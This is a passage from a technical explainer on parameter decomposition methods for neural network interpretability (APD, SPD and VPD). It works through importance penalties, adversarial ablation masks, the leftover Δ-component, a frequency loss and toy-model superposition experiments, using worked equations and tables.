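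Christensen and Smith point out that random masks also leave a subcomponent with an importance of 0 partly on in most runs, so it keeps receiving gradients from the output error and training can bring it back if it turns out to be useful. In APD, a component that top-k left out received no such gradients. Christensen and Smith nevertheless added a loss with every mask set exactly to $g$, because random masks make training noisier and the deterministic version helped it converge. Braun and colleagues advise against reading much into a low value of such a loss. They report that training on it makes reconstruction with those masks almost perfect, without showing that the decomposition has captured any more of the target model's computation. Keeping the random masks alongside it, as Christensen and Smith did, limits the harm from training on this loss, but its value is no longer useful as a test.

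Goodfire, the company that the SPD researchers joined, compares the method to a very fine-grained mixture of experts, in which a router switches on a few subnetworks for each input. The predicting networks resemble a router, but ordinary experts don't have to sum to the weights of an existing network, and the output doesn't have to stay the same when randomly chosen unused experts are partly switched on.

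### The coefficient as a threshold of effect size

The following illustration isolates a single subcomponent to show what the importance coefficient does. Suppose that removing the subcomponent completely changes the output by $a$, and that removing a fraction of it changes the output by the same fraction of $a$. With mask $m$, the error is

$$a(1-m)=a(1-g)(1-r)$$

The average of $(1-r)^2$ is $1/3$, so the expected squared error is $a^2(1-g)^2/3$. Now add the importance penalty with $p=1$, writing $\beta$ for $\beta_3$:

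$$\frac{a^2(1-g)^2}{3}+\beta g$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $g$ to zero gives $1-g=3\beta/(2a^2)$. Since $g$ can't be negative, the best importance is

$$g=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{3\beta}{2a^2}\Big)$$

With $\beta=0.003$, a subcomponent with $a=0.5$ has an importance of about 0.98, while one with $a=0.05$ has an importance of exactly 0. Importance reaches 0 at $a=\sqrt{1.5\beta}$, or about 0.067. The coefficient $\beta$ therefore sets the effect size below which a subcomponent counts as unimportant, and the number of active subcomponents is the number above that threshold.

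The doubling network from the first section has a second output of 0.2 on the input $(1,\,0.1)$, all of which comes from $B$. With the same $\beta$, $B$ has an importance of 0.89. If the second input were 0.03 instead, $B$'s effect would be 0.06 and its importance would be 0. SPD would then give up some output reconstruction for minimality. The loss from one faint feature is small, but an input with many faint features would lose them all at once.

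This may explain why Bushnaq and colleagues found the coefficient "much more forgiving" than $k$. The boundary grows only with the square root of $\beta$, so a tenfold increase from 0.003 to 0.03 moves it from 0.067 to 0.21. Every mechanism whose effect is larger than the boundary stays on. In APD, by contrast, a slightly low $k$ forces some necessary component off no matter how large its effect is. For language models, however, Braun and colleagues list the importance coefficient among the most sensitive settings.

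These numbers don't apply directly to real runs. Bushnaq and colleagues used 0.003 with $p=1$ for the five-feature superposition model, but the layerwise loss adds a second error term, and averaging the squared error over several outputs reduces the weight of each output's error. Subcomponents also interact, because if two of them push the same output in the same direction, losing both causes a larger squared error than the sum of the squared errors from losing each alone.

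Part of the trade-off still affects the weights. The earlier trick of adding 0.2 to $A$ so that it could produce $(2,\,0.2)$ by itself fails in SPD, because $B$ doesn't stay off after it loses its importance. Its random mask switches it partly back on, so the second output lies anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. A smaller addition can still help if the two inputs always come in the same ratio. While $B$'s importance is below 1, the second output is slightly too low on average, and a tiny extra entry in $A$ compensates. The faithfulness loss grows with the square of that entry, whereas the improvement in the output is proportional to the entry itself, so the best value is slightly above zero. Inputs on which only the first feature is active would lower that value.

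### Why the weights don't shrink

APD's simplicity penalty acted on the singular values, so shrinking a component always lowered the penalty. SPD's penalty acts on the importance $g$. An importance of 0.98 allows masks between 0.98 and 1 rather than multiplying the weights by 0.98, and the network with all its masks at 1 still has the full weights. For the same $g$, shrinking the subcomponent would leave its penalty unchanged and increase the faithfulness loss.

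Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the importances shrink, but they don't consider this very harmful, because an importance is only the lower limit for the mask. If anything, the small remaining pressure is toward larger weights. Masks between 0.98 and 1 average 0.99, so the reconstruction loss alone would make a subcomponent about 1% too large, but the faithfulness loss keeps it close to the right size.

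This removes APD's conflict between simplicity and an exact sum, but only while the importances of necessary subcomponents stay near 1. A sweep of the penalty coefficient on one of the toy models shows that when the coefficient is far too high, the masks of these subcomponents vary widely and the output gets worse.

### The exponent and the temptation to split

The exponent $p$ determines how the penalty treats intermediate importances. With $p=2$, the total in the illustration is $a^2(1-g)^2/3+\beta g^2$, and the best importance is

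$$g=\frac{a^2}{a^2+3\beta}$$

This is exactly zero only when $a=0$. For $a=0.05$ and $\beta=0.003$ it is about 0.22, so the subcomponent that was off with $p=1$ is now partly on.

An exponent below 1 has the opposite effect. With $p=0.4$, the best importance is 0 until $a$ reaches about 0.093, where it jumps to 0.75. As $p$ approaches 0, the penalty approaches a count of active subcomponents, and the best importance becomes either 0 or 1.

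| Effect of removal, $a$ | $g$ with $p=2$ | $g$ with $p=1$ | $g$ with $p=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Low exponents thus give the cleanest answers, but they are harder to train with. When $p$ is below 1, the slope of $g^p$ becomes infinite as $g$ approaches 0, so a subcomponent that drops to 0 early tends to stay there even if it is needed later. With $p=2$ the slope at 0 is zero, so the penalty does not hold a subcomponent there. Bushnaq and colleagues used $p=2$ for most of their toy models. VPD starts at 2 and steadily lowers the exponent to 0.4 during training, which Braun and colleagues describe as starting with the easy problem and moving towards a closer approximation of the count. After training with $p=2$ alone, a researcher has to choose a cut-off for $g$ to count the active subcomponents.

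An exponent above 1 would be a bad idea in sparse dictionary learning, where the penalty usually applies to the size of an activation. With $p=2$, replacing one activation of 1 with two of 0.5 lowers the penalty from 1 to $0.25+0.25=0.5$, which encourages features to split. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that SPD doesn't have this problem. If training split a necessary subcomponent in half, the output would still require both halves, so each would have an importance of about 1 and the penalty would rise from about 1 to about 2, whatever the exponent.

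The argument works for subcomponents with a substantial effect, but it is weaker for those that count as inactive ($g=0$) and still have a small effect. In the illustration, a subcomponent with $g=0$ has an expected squared error of $a^2/3$. If it splits into two equal halves with independent masks, their errors partly average out and the total falls by an eighth, to $7a^2/24$, with no importance penalty in either case. The gain is tiny, because $a$ is small for any subcomponent that training leaves inactive, and it comes only from sampling the masks at random. The worst permitted masks give an error of $a^2$ with or without the split, so VPD's search for worst-case masks does not favor splitting in this way.

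SPD did produce some spurious splitting when the coefficient was too high, but for another reason. The clamp that keeps importances between 0 and 1 is flat outside that range, so a prediction below 0 would have no gradient and could never recover. SPD therefore gave the clamp a slight slope below 0, which let importances and masks become slightly negative. Bushnaq and colleagues reasoned that scaling an irrelevant subcomponent a little below zero should be harmless. In a forum post about VPD, Braun and colleagues call this a "math bug" and blame the splitting on it. VPD keeps the mask at 0 or above but still lets a small gradient through, and with that change the splitting largely disappeared.

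### Would any coefficient above zero do?

Bushnaq and colleagues claim in a footnote that, in an ideal setting, it shouldn't matter how small the coefficient is. Any value above zero, however tiny, should make the desired decomposition the best possible solution. They name three conditions:

- The loss has no noise from using batches.
- Numbers have unlimited precision.
- Inactive mechanisms have no effect at all on the output.

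The illustration shows why this is plausible. Suppose every unnecessary subcomponent has $a=0$ and every necessary one has a fixed $a>0$. Removing an unnecessary subcomponent then does no harm, so any positive penalty switches it off. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the importances of the necessary ones approach 1 and the other losses approach zero. The trade-off disappears in this limit, and the penalty only breaks ties between decompositions that reproduce the network equally well.

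None of the three conditions holds in practice. Training uses finite batches and usually a single random draw of the masks per step, so the gradient of a very small penalty would be negligible compared with the noise. Computers also round numbers, although this is probably the least serious of the three problems. Finally, the claim is about the best solution that exists, which gradient descent may not reach in the 30,000 to 200,000 steps of the SPD experiments.

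The third condition matters most because it fails for a reason inside the target model. In superposition, unused mechanisms still interfere a little with the ones in use, so removing an unused mechanism changes the output slightly, and its $a$ is above zero. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and suggest estimating the size of the interference and making sure the reconstruction losses are no larger than the interference could plausibly cause.

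The coefficient has to be high enough to switch off interference and low enough to keep real mechanisms on. Suppose, in the illustration with $p=1$, that interference has effects of up to 0.05 and the weakest real mechanism has an effect of 0.1. Any coefficient between about 0.0017 and 0.0067 separates them. If interference also reached 0.1, no coefficient could separate them, and the researcher would have to choose between losing some mechanisms and counting some interference as mechanism. On toy models, researchers can use the known answer to tell whether the coefficient is too high or too low. For other networks, they have only heuristics.

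### What one layer can't predict

Each predicting network in SPD receives one number, the inner activation of its own subcomponent. But whether that subcomponent is needed to compute the output may depend on what happens elsewhere in the model. For instance, a later ReLU might remove the subcomponent's effect on some inputs and preserve it on others, even though the inner activation is the same.

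The predicting network must then give the same importance to all these inputs. Suppose the subcomponent matters in only a fraction $q$ of them. The expected error in the illustration becomes $q\,a^2(1-g)^2/3$, and with $p=1$ the best importance is

$$g=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{3\beta}{2qa^2}\Big)$$

With $a=0.5$, $\beta=0.003$ and $q=0.1$, this gives an importance of 0.82. The subcomponent counts as active on all the inputs, although nine out of ten don't need it. If $q$ falls below 0.018, the importance drops to 0 and the output is wrong on the few inputs that need the subcomponent. In both cases, the count of active subcomponents would be misleading even if the weights were decomposed perfectly.

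Bushnaq and colleagues recognise that predicting importances layer by layer may leave more subcomponents active than necessary, and suggest using information from the whole network. This problem is more pressing in language models. Christensen and Smith give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", where the second "bank" is probably more important than the first for predicting what comes after "manager". If the two words have the same representation when they enter a weight matrix, SPD's predicting networks must assign them the same importance. Christensen and Smith therefore add a small attention layer before these networks so that each prediction can use other words in the text.

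VPD replaces all the separate networks with one eight-layer transformer. For each token, the transformer takes the activations entering all 24 weight matrices, 27,648 numbers in total, and predicts 38,912 importances. It can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Going by the dimensions that Braun and colleagues list, it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose.

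In sparse dictionary learning, such a powerful encoder would be a concern, because it might compute a feature that the target model doesn't represent. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that SPD can use any method of predicting importances, however complex, because the predictions only set lower limits on the masks. The subcomponents must still produce the right output when the masks are higher. This is a good defence if training tests the higher masks, but with thousands of subcomponents and one random draw per step, training covers very few of the possible combinations.

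## Adversarial ablation and exact sums: what random checks leave open

SPD's random masks test whether a decomposition survives typical ablations. VPD also searches for the most damaging, or adversarial, ablations. It adds a leftover component to each weight matrix so that the components sum exactly to the original weights. Both changes make errors easier to detect and can increase the number of subcomponents that count as active.

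### Two components that cancel

Suppose two components contribute +1 and −1 to an output, so they cancel. If both have an importance of 0, their masks $m_1$ and $m_2$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the output changes by $m_1-m_2$.

| Test | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Remove both | 0 |
| Independent random masks | 1/6 on average |
| Worst masks (one component on, the other off) | 1 |

Testing only joint removal would make both components look unimportant. Random masks reveal the problem because each has a variance of 1/12, for a total of 1/6. With an importance coefficient of 0.003, keeping both components fully on adds a penalty of only 0.006, so even SPD would keep them on.

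Whether this pair is a defect depends on how the pieces are grouped. If both belonged to one parameter component, a single mask $m$ would multiply both, and they would always cancel because $m-m=0$. SPD and VPD mask every subcomponent separately because the grouping comes later. In the VPD report, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues acknowledge that separate masking makes the test stricter than necessary, though they don't know whether it causes problems in practice. They suggest that future methods could group subcomponents during training and choose the masks accordingly.

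### A hundred small effects

Random masks are much less informative when many small effects can add up. Suppose 100 unimportant components each contribute 0.1 or −0.1 to an output, with fifty of each sign, so that they cancel when all are on. Under random masks, the variance of the output is $100\times0.01/12$, so the typical error is about 0.29. Keeping the fifty positive components and removing the fifty negative ones would give an error of 5.

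For $n$ components of size $\varepsilon$, again with half of each sign, the typical random error is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/12}$ and the worst error is $\varepsilon n/2$. The worst error is therefore $\sqrt{3n}$ times the typical one, or about 17 times for a hundred components and 173 times for ten thousand. More random draws hardly help. In the example, fewer than one draw in $10^{15}$ would produce an error as large as 2.5, and the VPD run on the language model covered only about 13 billion token positions.

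This affects which components count as active. With a penalty coefficient of 0.003, keeping all hundred components on adds a penalty of 0.3. Leaving them off adds an average squared error of 0.083 under random masks, but 25 under the worst masks. SPD would therefore leave them off, while a method that tested the worst masks would keep them on.

The VPD paper reports that random masks were sufficient in many toy settings. On language models, however, decompositions trained without the adversarial loss allowed masks that made the output worse than random.

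Keeping all hundred components on isn't necessarily correct. If the same fifty contribute +0.1 on every input, one fixed set of ablations would change the output on every input, and the decomposition has a systematic defect. But the contributions might be interference from superposition, with signs that vary from input to input. This interference does little harm to the network's output because most of it cancels. An adversary that can choose new masks for each input can always remove the negative contributions and keep the positive ones.

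To be fully robust to adversarial ablation, a decomposition of a network in superposition would have to mark the interfering components as important on nearly every input. Its descriptions would then no longer be short, so it would give up minimality. The VPD researchers therefore consider full robustness too strict a demand.

Masks tuned to one input's interference cause much smaller errors on other inputs. If another input has its own random arrangement of fifty positive and fifty negative contributions, the masks that caused an error of 5 on the original input typically cause an error of about 0.5 on this one. Testing the same masks on many inputs can therefore separate systematic defects from interference.

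### Searching for damaging masks

VPD searches for masks by projected gradient ascent. The masks have the same form as in SPD, $m=g+(1-g)r$, but an optimiser chooses $r$. It computes how the output error changes with each $r$, moves every $r$ in the direction that increases the error, and clamps the results between 0 and 1. The search can't change the mask of a subcomponent with an importance of 1.

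For the cancelling pair, the error is $(m_1-m_2)^2$, which has a slope of $2(m_1-m_2)$ in $m_1$ and the opposite slope in $m_2$. Starting from 0.6 and 0.5 and moving by half the slope each time, the search needs three updates:

| Updates | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

In a deep network, gradient ascent can get stuck at a local maximum, so the error it finds is only a lower bound on the worst possible error.

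To evaluate a finished decomposition, the VPD researchers start a new search on each batch. They use the same $r$ values for every text and token position in the batch, so the search can't tailor masks to one input's interference.

A full search at every training step would take too much computation. During training, VPD therefore keeps separate $r$ values for each slot in the batch (say, position 40 of text 7) and carries them over to the next batch, updating them three times per batch. At the VPD run's learning rate of 0.01, an $r$ would need roughly thirty batches to move from 0 to 1, and its slot would hold a different text each time. That should make it hard to exploit the interference in any single text. However, training could trap these long-lived masks at a local peak where they no longer do much damage, so the evaluation starts with new ones.

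VPD also keeps SPD's random masks and gives the two kinds of test equal weight. According to the VPD report, the random masks mainly prevent training from stalling early on, and they also stop it from focusing on the worst cases at the expense of typical ones.

### How much robustness to demand

The VPD researchers say they have no fully satisfying answer. They suggest starting from what a researcher might do with the decomposition, then asking which ablations are realistic and on which inputs the network should still behave correctly afterwards.

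Their example is an edit that removes some of a model's knowledge of biology by masking subcomponents that matter only in biology contexts. The edited model should behave as before on everything else. The chosen masks are very unlikely to happen to match the interference on some unrelated input, and if they did, the model would misbehave only on that input. A systematic defect could affect many unrelated inputs at once.

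They also concede that the interfering circuits play a small part in the computation, so a description that leaves them out is mostly but not completely mechanistically faithful. They usually consider this worthwhile because the description is much shorter and still predicts the network's behaviour in almost every case of interest.

This seems reasonable for editing, where the researcher knows which ablations to make. It is less helpful for combining explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole network, because that could involve an enormous number of combinations. The VPD researchers are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough for this, mainly because nobody knows how much robustness is needed.

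One of their ideas for improving the search is to concentrate on masks that switch on the subcomponents needed for other inputs in the same batch. This might help, because these are the combinations that arise when someone merges two explanations.

For now, the test result depends on how long the search runs, and the measured error on the language model rises steeply with the number of steps. As a rough rule, the VPD researchers keep the number of steps times the learning rate at about 2, so that a longer search takes smaller steps.

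### Making the sum exact

The leftover component of weight matrix $l$ is whatever its subcomponents fail to add up to:

$$\Delta^l=W^l-\sum_c U_c^l(V_c^l)^\top$$

This is the Δ-component. With it included and every mask set to 1, the network has exactly the target model's weights. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says the subcomponents "sum exactly to the original network", but that is true only if Δ counts as one of them.

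This guarantee means little on its own, because the junk decomposition from the first section also had an exact sum, thanks to its leftover component $R$. A Δ-component can have any rank, so it could contain a lot of complicated computation. To guard against this, VPD fixes Δ's importance at 0, so both the random and the adversarial masks can remove it, and training penalises any effect on the output. A further loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$, keeps Δ small. It has the same formula as SPD's faithfulness loss, but SPD left the gap out of the masked network, while VPD includes it as a component that can be switched on and off.

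The doubling network shows why this matters. The earlier trick added an entry of 0.2 to $A$, so that the new component $A'$ could produce the correct output, $(2,\,0.2)$, on the input $(1,\,0.1)$ without $B$. Now Δ contains an entry of −0.2 to correct the sum. If only $A'$ counts as important, the second output is

$$0.2\,(1+m_B-m_\Delta)$$

so $B$ and Δ form a cancelling pair like the one above, at a fifth of the size. The table compares this with the original $A$ and $B$, also with $B$ counted as unimportant. The entries are squared errors.

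| Input and masks | $A$ and $B$ | $A'$, $B$ and Δ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,0.1)$, random | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| $(1,\,0.1)$, worst | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| $(1,\,0)$, random | 0 | 0.013 |
| $(1,\,0)$, worst | 0 | 0.04 |

If the second input is nearly always a tenth of the first, the trick halves the average error under random masks, so training with them favours it. Under the worst masks, the trick doesn't reduce the error on $(1,\,0.1)$ and increases it on $(1,\,0)$. It also incurs the penalty on Δ.

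The VPD researchers report that results aren't very sensitive to the coefficient of this penalty. They recommend raising it tenfold at a time until removing Δ, with everything else on, has a negligible effect on the output. For the language model they used a coefficient of $10^7$. At the end of training the average squared entry of Δ was $2.4\times10^{-6}$, so the penalty contributed about 24.0 of the total loss of 24.6. The sum of the subcomponents was close to the original weights but not exactly equal to them.

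### Five losses

Training minimises

$$\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}}+\beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}+\beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}+\beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

with these coefficients for the language model:

| Loss | Purpose | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Right output under damaging masks | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Right output under random masks | 0.5 |
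| Importance | Few active subcomponents per token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | No subcomponent active too often | 0.0001 |
| Δ | Small leftover | 10,000,000 |

Both reconstruction losses compute the output error as a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The loss coefficients aren't comparable because the losses have very different scales. The adversarial and frequency losses are the main additions to SPD.

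### The frequency penalty

SPD treats every rank-one matrix as equally simple, but a single rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose that only one of the two inputs is ever non-zero at a time. As a single subcomponent, the matrix on the left is active on every input. Split in two, it still has one active subcomponent per input. The importance loss is the same either way, so it gives training no reason to separate the two jobs.

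The VPD researchers saw signs of this problem in some of their decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated roles, one when the incoming activations pointed strongly along the subcomponent's reading direction and another when they pointed the opposite way. The researchers also describe a theoretical network with 64 rank-one circuits in groups of eight, where only one circuit is active at a time. Each group adds up to another rank-one matrix, so eight subcomponents, rather than 64, would satisfy the importance loss.

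The frequency loss penalises heavily used subcomponents more than proportionally. Let $s_c$ be the sum of $|g_c|^p$ over all the token positions in a batch. If importances are all 0 or 1, this is the number of positions where subcomponent $c$ is active. For a batch of $B$ texts with $T$ tokens each,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$$

where $c$ runs over the subcomponents of all the matrices. Suppose the combined matrix above is active at 1,000 positions, and each half at 500. Before division by $BT$, the importance loss is 1,000 in both cases, while the frequency loss is 9,967 for the combined matrix and 8,969 for the two halves. With the frequency loss weighted half as much as the importance loss, splitting lowers the total by about 8%.

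Description length motivates the logarithm. Storing a subcomponent with limited precision introduces a small error, which does harm at every position where the subcomponent matters. A subcomponent that matters at more positions therefore needs more bits to keep the total harm below a given limit. If the harm grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent that matters at a thousand times as many positions needs about five more bits.

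The VPD researchers say they found the formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident it is the best choice. The formula also depends on the batch size. Doubling the batch doubles $s_c$ and adds about 1 to the logarithm, which at these coefficients has nearly the same effect as raising the importance coefficient by half.

The penalty also reflects a judgement about what counts as a mechanism. VPD separates the two inputs of the matrix above because they aren't used together, but someone could reasonably say that the matrix has a single function, adding them.

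### Splitting one mechanism into many

A penalty on frequent use creates an incentive to replace a general mechanism with many narrow ones, each used on only a few inputs. Requiring that unimportant subcomponents be removable in any combination is supposed to prevent this. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues claim that, because of this requirement, VPD does not suffer from feature splitting "either in principle or in practice".

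We can test their argument on a weight matrix that copies its two input coordinates unchanged. Suppose the training data are three vectors of length one, pointing at 0°, 60° and 120°. The natural decomposition has one subcomponent per coordinate. The vector at 0° needs only one subcomponent and the other two vectors need both, so the average is 1.67 subcomponents per vector.

A narrow decomposition has a subcomponent $uu^\top$ for each input, where $u$ is the input's direction. Each one reproduces its input perfectly when the others are off, but the three add up to 1.5 times the original matrix, so Δ has to subtract the excess. On the input $(1,0)$, the first subcomponent alone gives $(1,0)$. If the second is also on, the output is $(1.25,\,0.43)$, which is too long and points in the wrong direction.

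Scaling the narrow subcomponents down to two thirds makes the sum exact without Δ, but each is then too weak to reproduce its input alone. The options compare as follows:

| Decomposition | Active per input | Squared error, random masks | Squared error, worst masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per coordinate | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |
| One per input, full size | 1 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| One per input, two-thirds size | 1 | 0.046 | 0.11 |
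| Two-thirds size, all three on | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With an importance coefficient of 0.003, using one subcomponent instead of 1.67 lowers the penalty by only 0.002, far less than any of the errors. Random masks are therefore enough to give the natural decomposition the lower total loss. If the importances were used as the masks, the full-size narrow decomposition would look perfect.

The argument is weaker for mechanisms with many dimensions, because the saving grows with the number of subcomponents that a narrow one replaces, while the error from overlapping directions need not. If an input of length one needs a hundred ordinary subcomponents, replacing them with a single narrow one saves almost 0.3 at the same coefficient, more than any error in the table. The frequency loss adds to the saving because narrow subcomponents are active less often. The claim "in principle" therefore holds only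 if the importance and frequency coefficients are small enough compared with the errors that splitting would cause. In practice, the VPD researchers found that the number of subcomponents in use on their language model stayed roughly constant when they made more available.

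## Experiments on toy models of superposition

The toy model of superposition is small enough to work through by hand, so we can see exactly when minimality and faithfulness agree. Its formula is $\hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$. The expected decomposition has one component per column of $W$, each needed only when its feature is active (see the first section). The APD and SPD experiments used two sizes of the model, one with five features in two dimensions and the other with forty features in ten.

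The inputs are sparse. Each feature is zero 95% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five features, 77% of inputs are all zeros, 20% have one active feature and 2% have more than one. With forty features, 13% are all zeros and 60% have at least two active features.

### One feature at a time

Take the regular pentagon from the first section, with columns of length one. If only feature 1 is active, at full strength, the two-dimensional hidden vector is column 1 itself. Each output is then the dot product of its own column with column 1, plus the bias, with negative results set to zero. For $b=-0.31$:

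| Output | All five columns in place | Only column 1 in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1-0.31=0.69$ | $1-0.31=0.69$ |
| 2 and 5 (72° away) | $0.31-0.31=0$ | $0-0.31$, so 0 |
| 3 and 4 (144° away) | $-0.81-0.31$, so 0 | $0-0.31$, so 0 |

Removing the other four columns or scaling them down in any combination does not change the output, because a neighbouring column with mask $m$ gives $0.31m-0.31$, which is never above zero. Parameter faithfulness, minimality and mechanistic faithfulness all favour the same decomposition, because its five columns sum to $W$, one of them is enough for this input, and no permitted ablation changes the output.

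(An output of 0.69 is a poor copy of an input of 1, but a trained network can correct this by lengthening its columns. With columns of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a full-strength feature comes out as 1 and its neighbours still come out as 0.)

With unit columns, the bias of $b=-0.31$ also means that a feature with a strength below 0.31 produces no output, so it needs no component. On average 0.25 features are active per input, but only about 0.17 are strong enough to produce any output. This may be why APD worked with $k=0.211$, even though that is below the average number of active features.

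The agreement depends on the bias. At $b=-0.2$, outputs 2 and 5 would be 0.11 with all the columns and 0 with column 1 alone. Reproducing the output exactly would take three components for one feature, while using a single component would leave two small errors. In the APD paper, Braun and colleagues argue that the interference should be small and stay below the threshold that the network learns, so the outputs are "almost identical" with and without the other columns.

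### Two features at once

Some pairs of features conflict even at $b=-0.31$. Suppose features 1 and 3, whose columns are 144° apart, are both active at full strength. Their columns add up to 0.62 times column 2, so the hidden vector is the same as if feature 2 were active alone at a strength of 0.62. The network therefore outputs 0.31 for feature 2, which is absent, and 0 for the two features that are present.

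A faithful decomposition has to reproduce this mistake. Using only columns 1 and 3 gives the two components one would expect from the input, but makes output 2 equal 0 instead of 0.31. Column 2 is therefore needed as well, so the decomposition uses three components for two features.

This happens on roughly one input in 200, too rarely to influence training much, but it shows how much interference two dimensions produce. The root mean square cosine between two columns of the pentagon is 0.61. With forty columns of equal length in ten dimensions, it can be as low as 0.28.

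Braun and colleagues blame this interference for the trouble they had with the smaller model. They describe APD as "very brittle" there and got it to work only by computing the attributions from APD's own components instead of the target model. The same change didn't help in their other experiments. The larger model was easier to decompose, although its inputs usually have more features active.

### Two scores for a match

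Both papers compare the learned components with the columns of $W$ using two numbers. The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) measures direction. For each column of $W$, it finds the component whose corresponding column points most nearly the same way, takes the cosine of the angle between them, and averages over the $n$ features:

$$\mathrm{MMCS}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_c\frac{P_{c,:,j}\cdot W_{:,j}}{\|P_{c,:,j}\|\,\|W_{:,j}\|}$$

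Here $P_{c,:,j}$ is column $j$ of component $c$. A score of 1 means that every column has a component pointing in exactly its direction.

The mean L2 ratio (ML2R) measures size. It divides the length of each best-matching column by the length of the true one:

$$\mathrm{ML2R}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\|P_{c(j),:,j}\|}{\|W_{:,j}\|}$$

where $c(j)$ is the component that won the comparison for column $j$. A ratio below 1 indicates shrinkage.

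| Target model | APD, MMCS | APD, ML2R | SPD, MMCS | SPD, ML2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD's directions are good. A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of less than 4°, and 0.996 to about 5°. SPD's are closer still, with cosines that round to 1.000 and so angles of less than 2°. The two methods differ more in size than in direction. Bushnaq and colleagues give APD's ratio as approximately 0.9 for both models, which slightly understates it for the larger one.

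High scores alone are not enough to conclude that a decomposition succeeded. If APD returned all of $W$ as one component, every column would match itself perfectly and both scores would be 1. Extra components don't affect the scores, because only the best match for each column counts. For APD, the evidence against both failures is Braun and colleagues' plots of the five-feature model, in which each component consists mainly of one column.

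SPD is better protected than APD against a single component matching several columns. All the columns of a rank-one matrix lie along one line through the origin, but no two of the model's columns do, because they form the corners of a pentagon. Each subcomponent can therefore match only one column, and a perfect MMCS requires at least five subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD twenty. Five grew to the size of a column, and the weights of the other fifteen became negligible. They also report that the results held up with different random seeds and took less tuning than APD's.

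The VPD researchers report that spare subcomponents stayed unused in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including several toy models.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) got much the same result with a related method that decomposes gradients instead of weights. For each input, the method takes the gradient of the difference between the network's output and its output on another, randomly chosen input. It then looks for a small set of directions in parameter space, only a few of which are needed to reconstruct any one gradient. On the five-feature model, it found five rank-one directions nearly parallel to the network's columns, although some had the opposite sign because a gradient direction can point either way.

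Moving the weights along one of these directions mainly changed the output on inputs containing the corresponding feature. But the directions left 19% of the gradients unexplained, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features that are active together. Two of the three authors also developed APD and SPD, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. Still, the method evidently finds the columns without requiring the pieces to sum to $W$.

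### What a ratio of 0.9 does to the sum

If each component were nine tenths of its column and nothing else were added, the sum would be $0.9W$. The effect on the output would be larger than a tenth, because $W$ appears twice in the formula. In the worked case, a full-strength feature would come out as $0.81-0.31=0.50$ instead of 0.69.

APD's components, however, add up to $W$ despite the shrinkage, because the missing tenth of each column is in the other components (see the section on APD). Braun and colleagues suspect that each component picked up small amounts of its neighbours' columns while being trained to reproduce the interference.

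Components can therefore sum exactly to the original weights and still give the wrong output when only some of them are on. If component 3 contains nine tenths of column 3 and the other four components share the rest, feature 3 comes out as the correct 0.69 with all five components on, but as 0.50 with component 3 alone. Parameter faithfulness is perfect, but output reconstruction has an error of 0.19 on an input for which component 3 was supposed to be sufficient.

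Whether the error matters depends on how someone uses the decomposition. Removing component 3 would work well for deleting feature 3 from the network, because the remaining tenth of the column would act twice and contribute only 0.01, far too little to overcome the bias. But the component would be misleading for predicting how strongly the network responds to feature 3.

SPD largely eliminates the problem. With a ratio of 0.993, it leaves less than 1% of the column unaccounted for. In the forty-feature model, the subcomponents are about 1% too large, which is consistent with SPD's random masks pushing their size up slightly.

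### A part that is always on

So far a good decomposition has needed only a few components per input. Bushnaq and colleagues also tested a model in which it can't. They inserted an identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector unchanged, between the two existing steps:

$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I\,Wx+b)$$

The new matrix does no useful computation, but without it no signal would reach the output. In the five-feature model it has rank two, so building it requires at least two rank-one subcomponents. The expected total is therefore $5+2=7$ subcomponents for that model and $40+10=50$ for the larger one.

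SPD again recovered the columns of $W$, with an MMCS of 1.000 for both model sizes and L2 ratios of 0.992 and 1.031. In the smaller model, it represented the identity matrix with two of the twenty available subcomponents, which summed to the original matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues expected nearly all of the identity's subcomponents to be active on every input, but this can't hold for blank inputs, where the hidden vector is zero and so every subcomponent outputs zero.

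Geometry explains why the identity's two subcomponents are nearly always needed together. One can write the identity as

$$I=pp^\top+qq^\top$$

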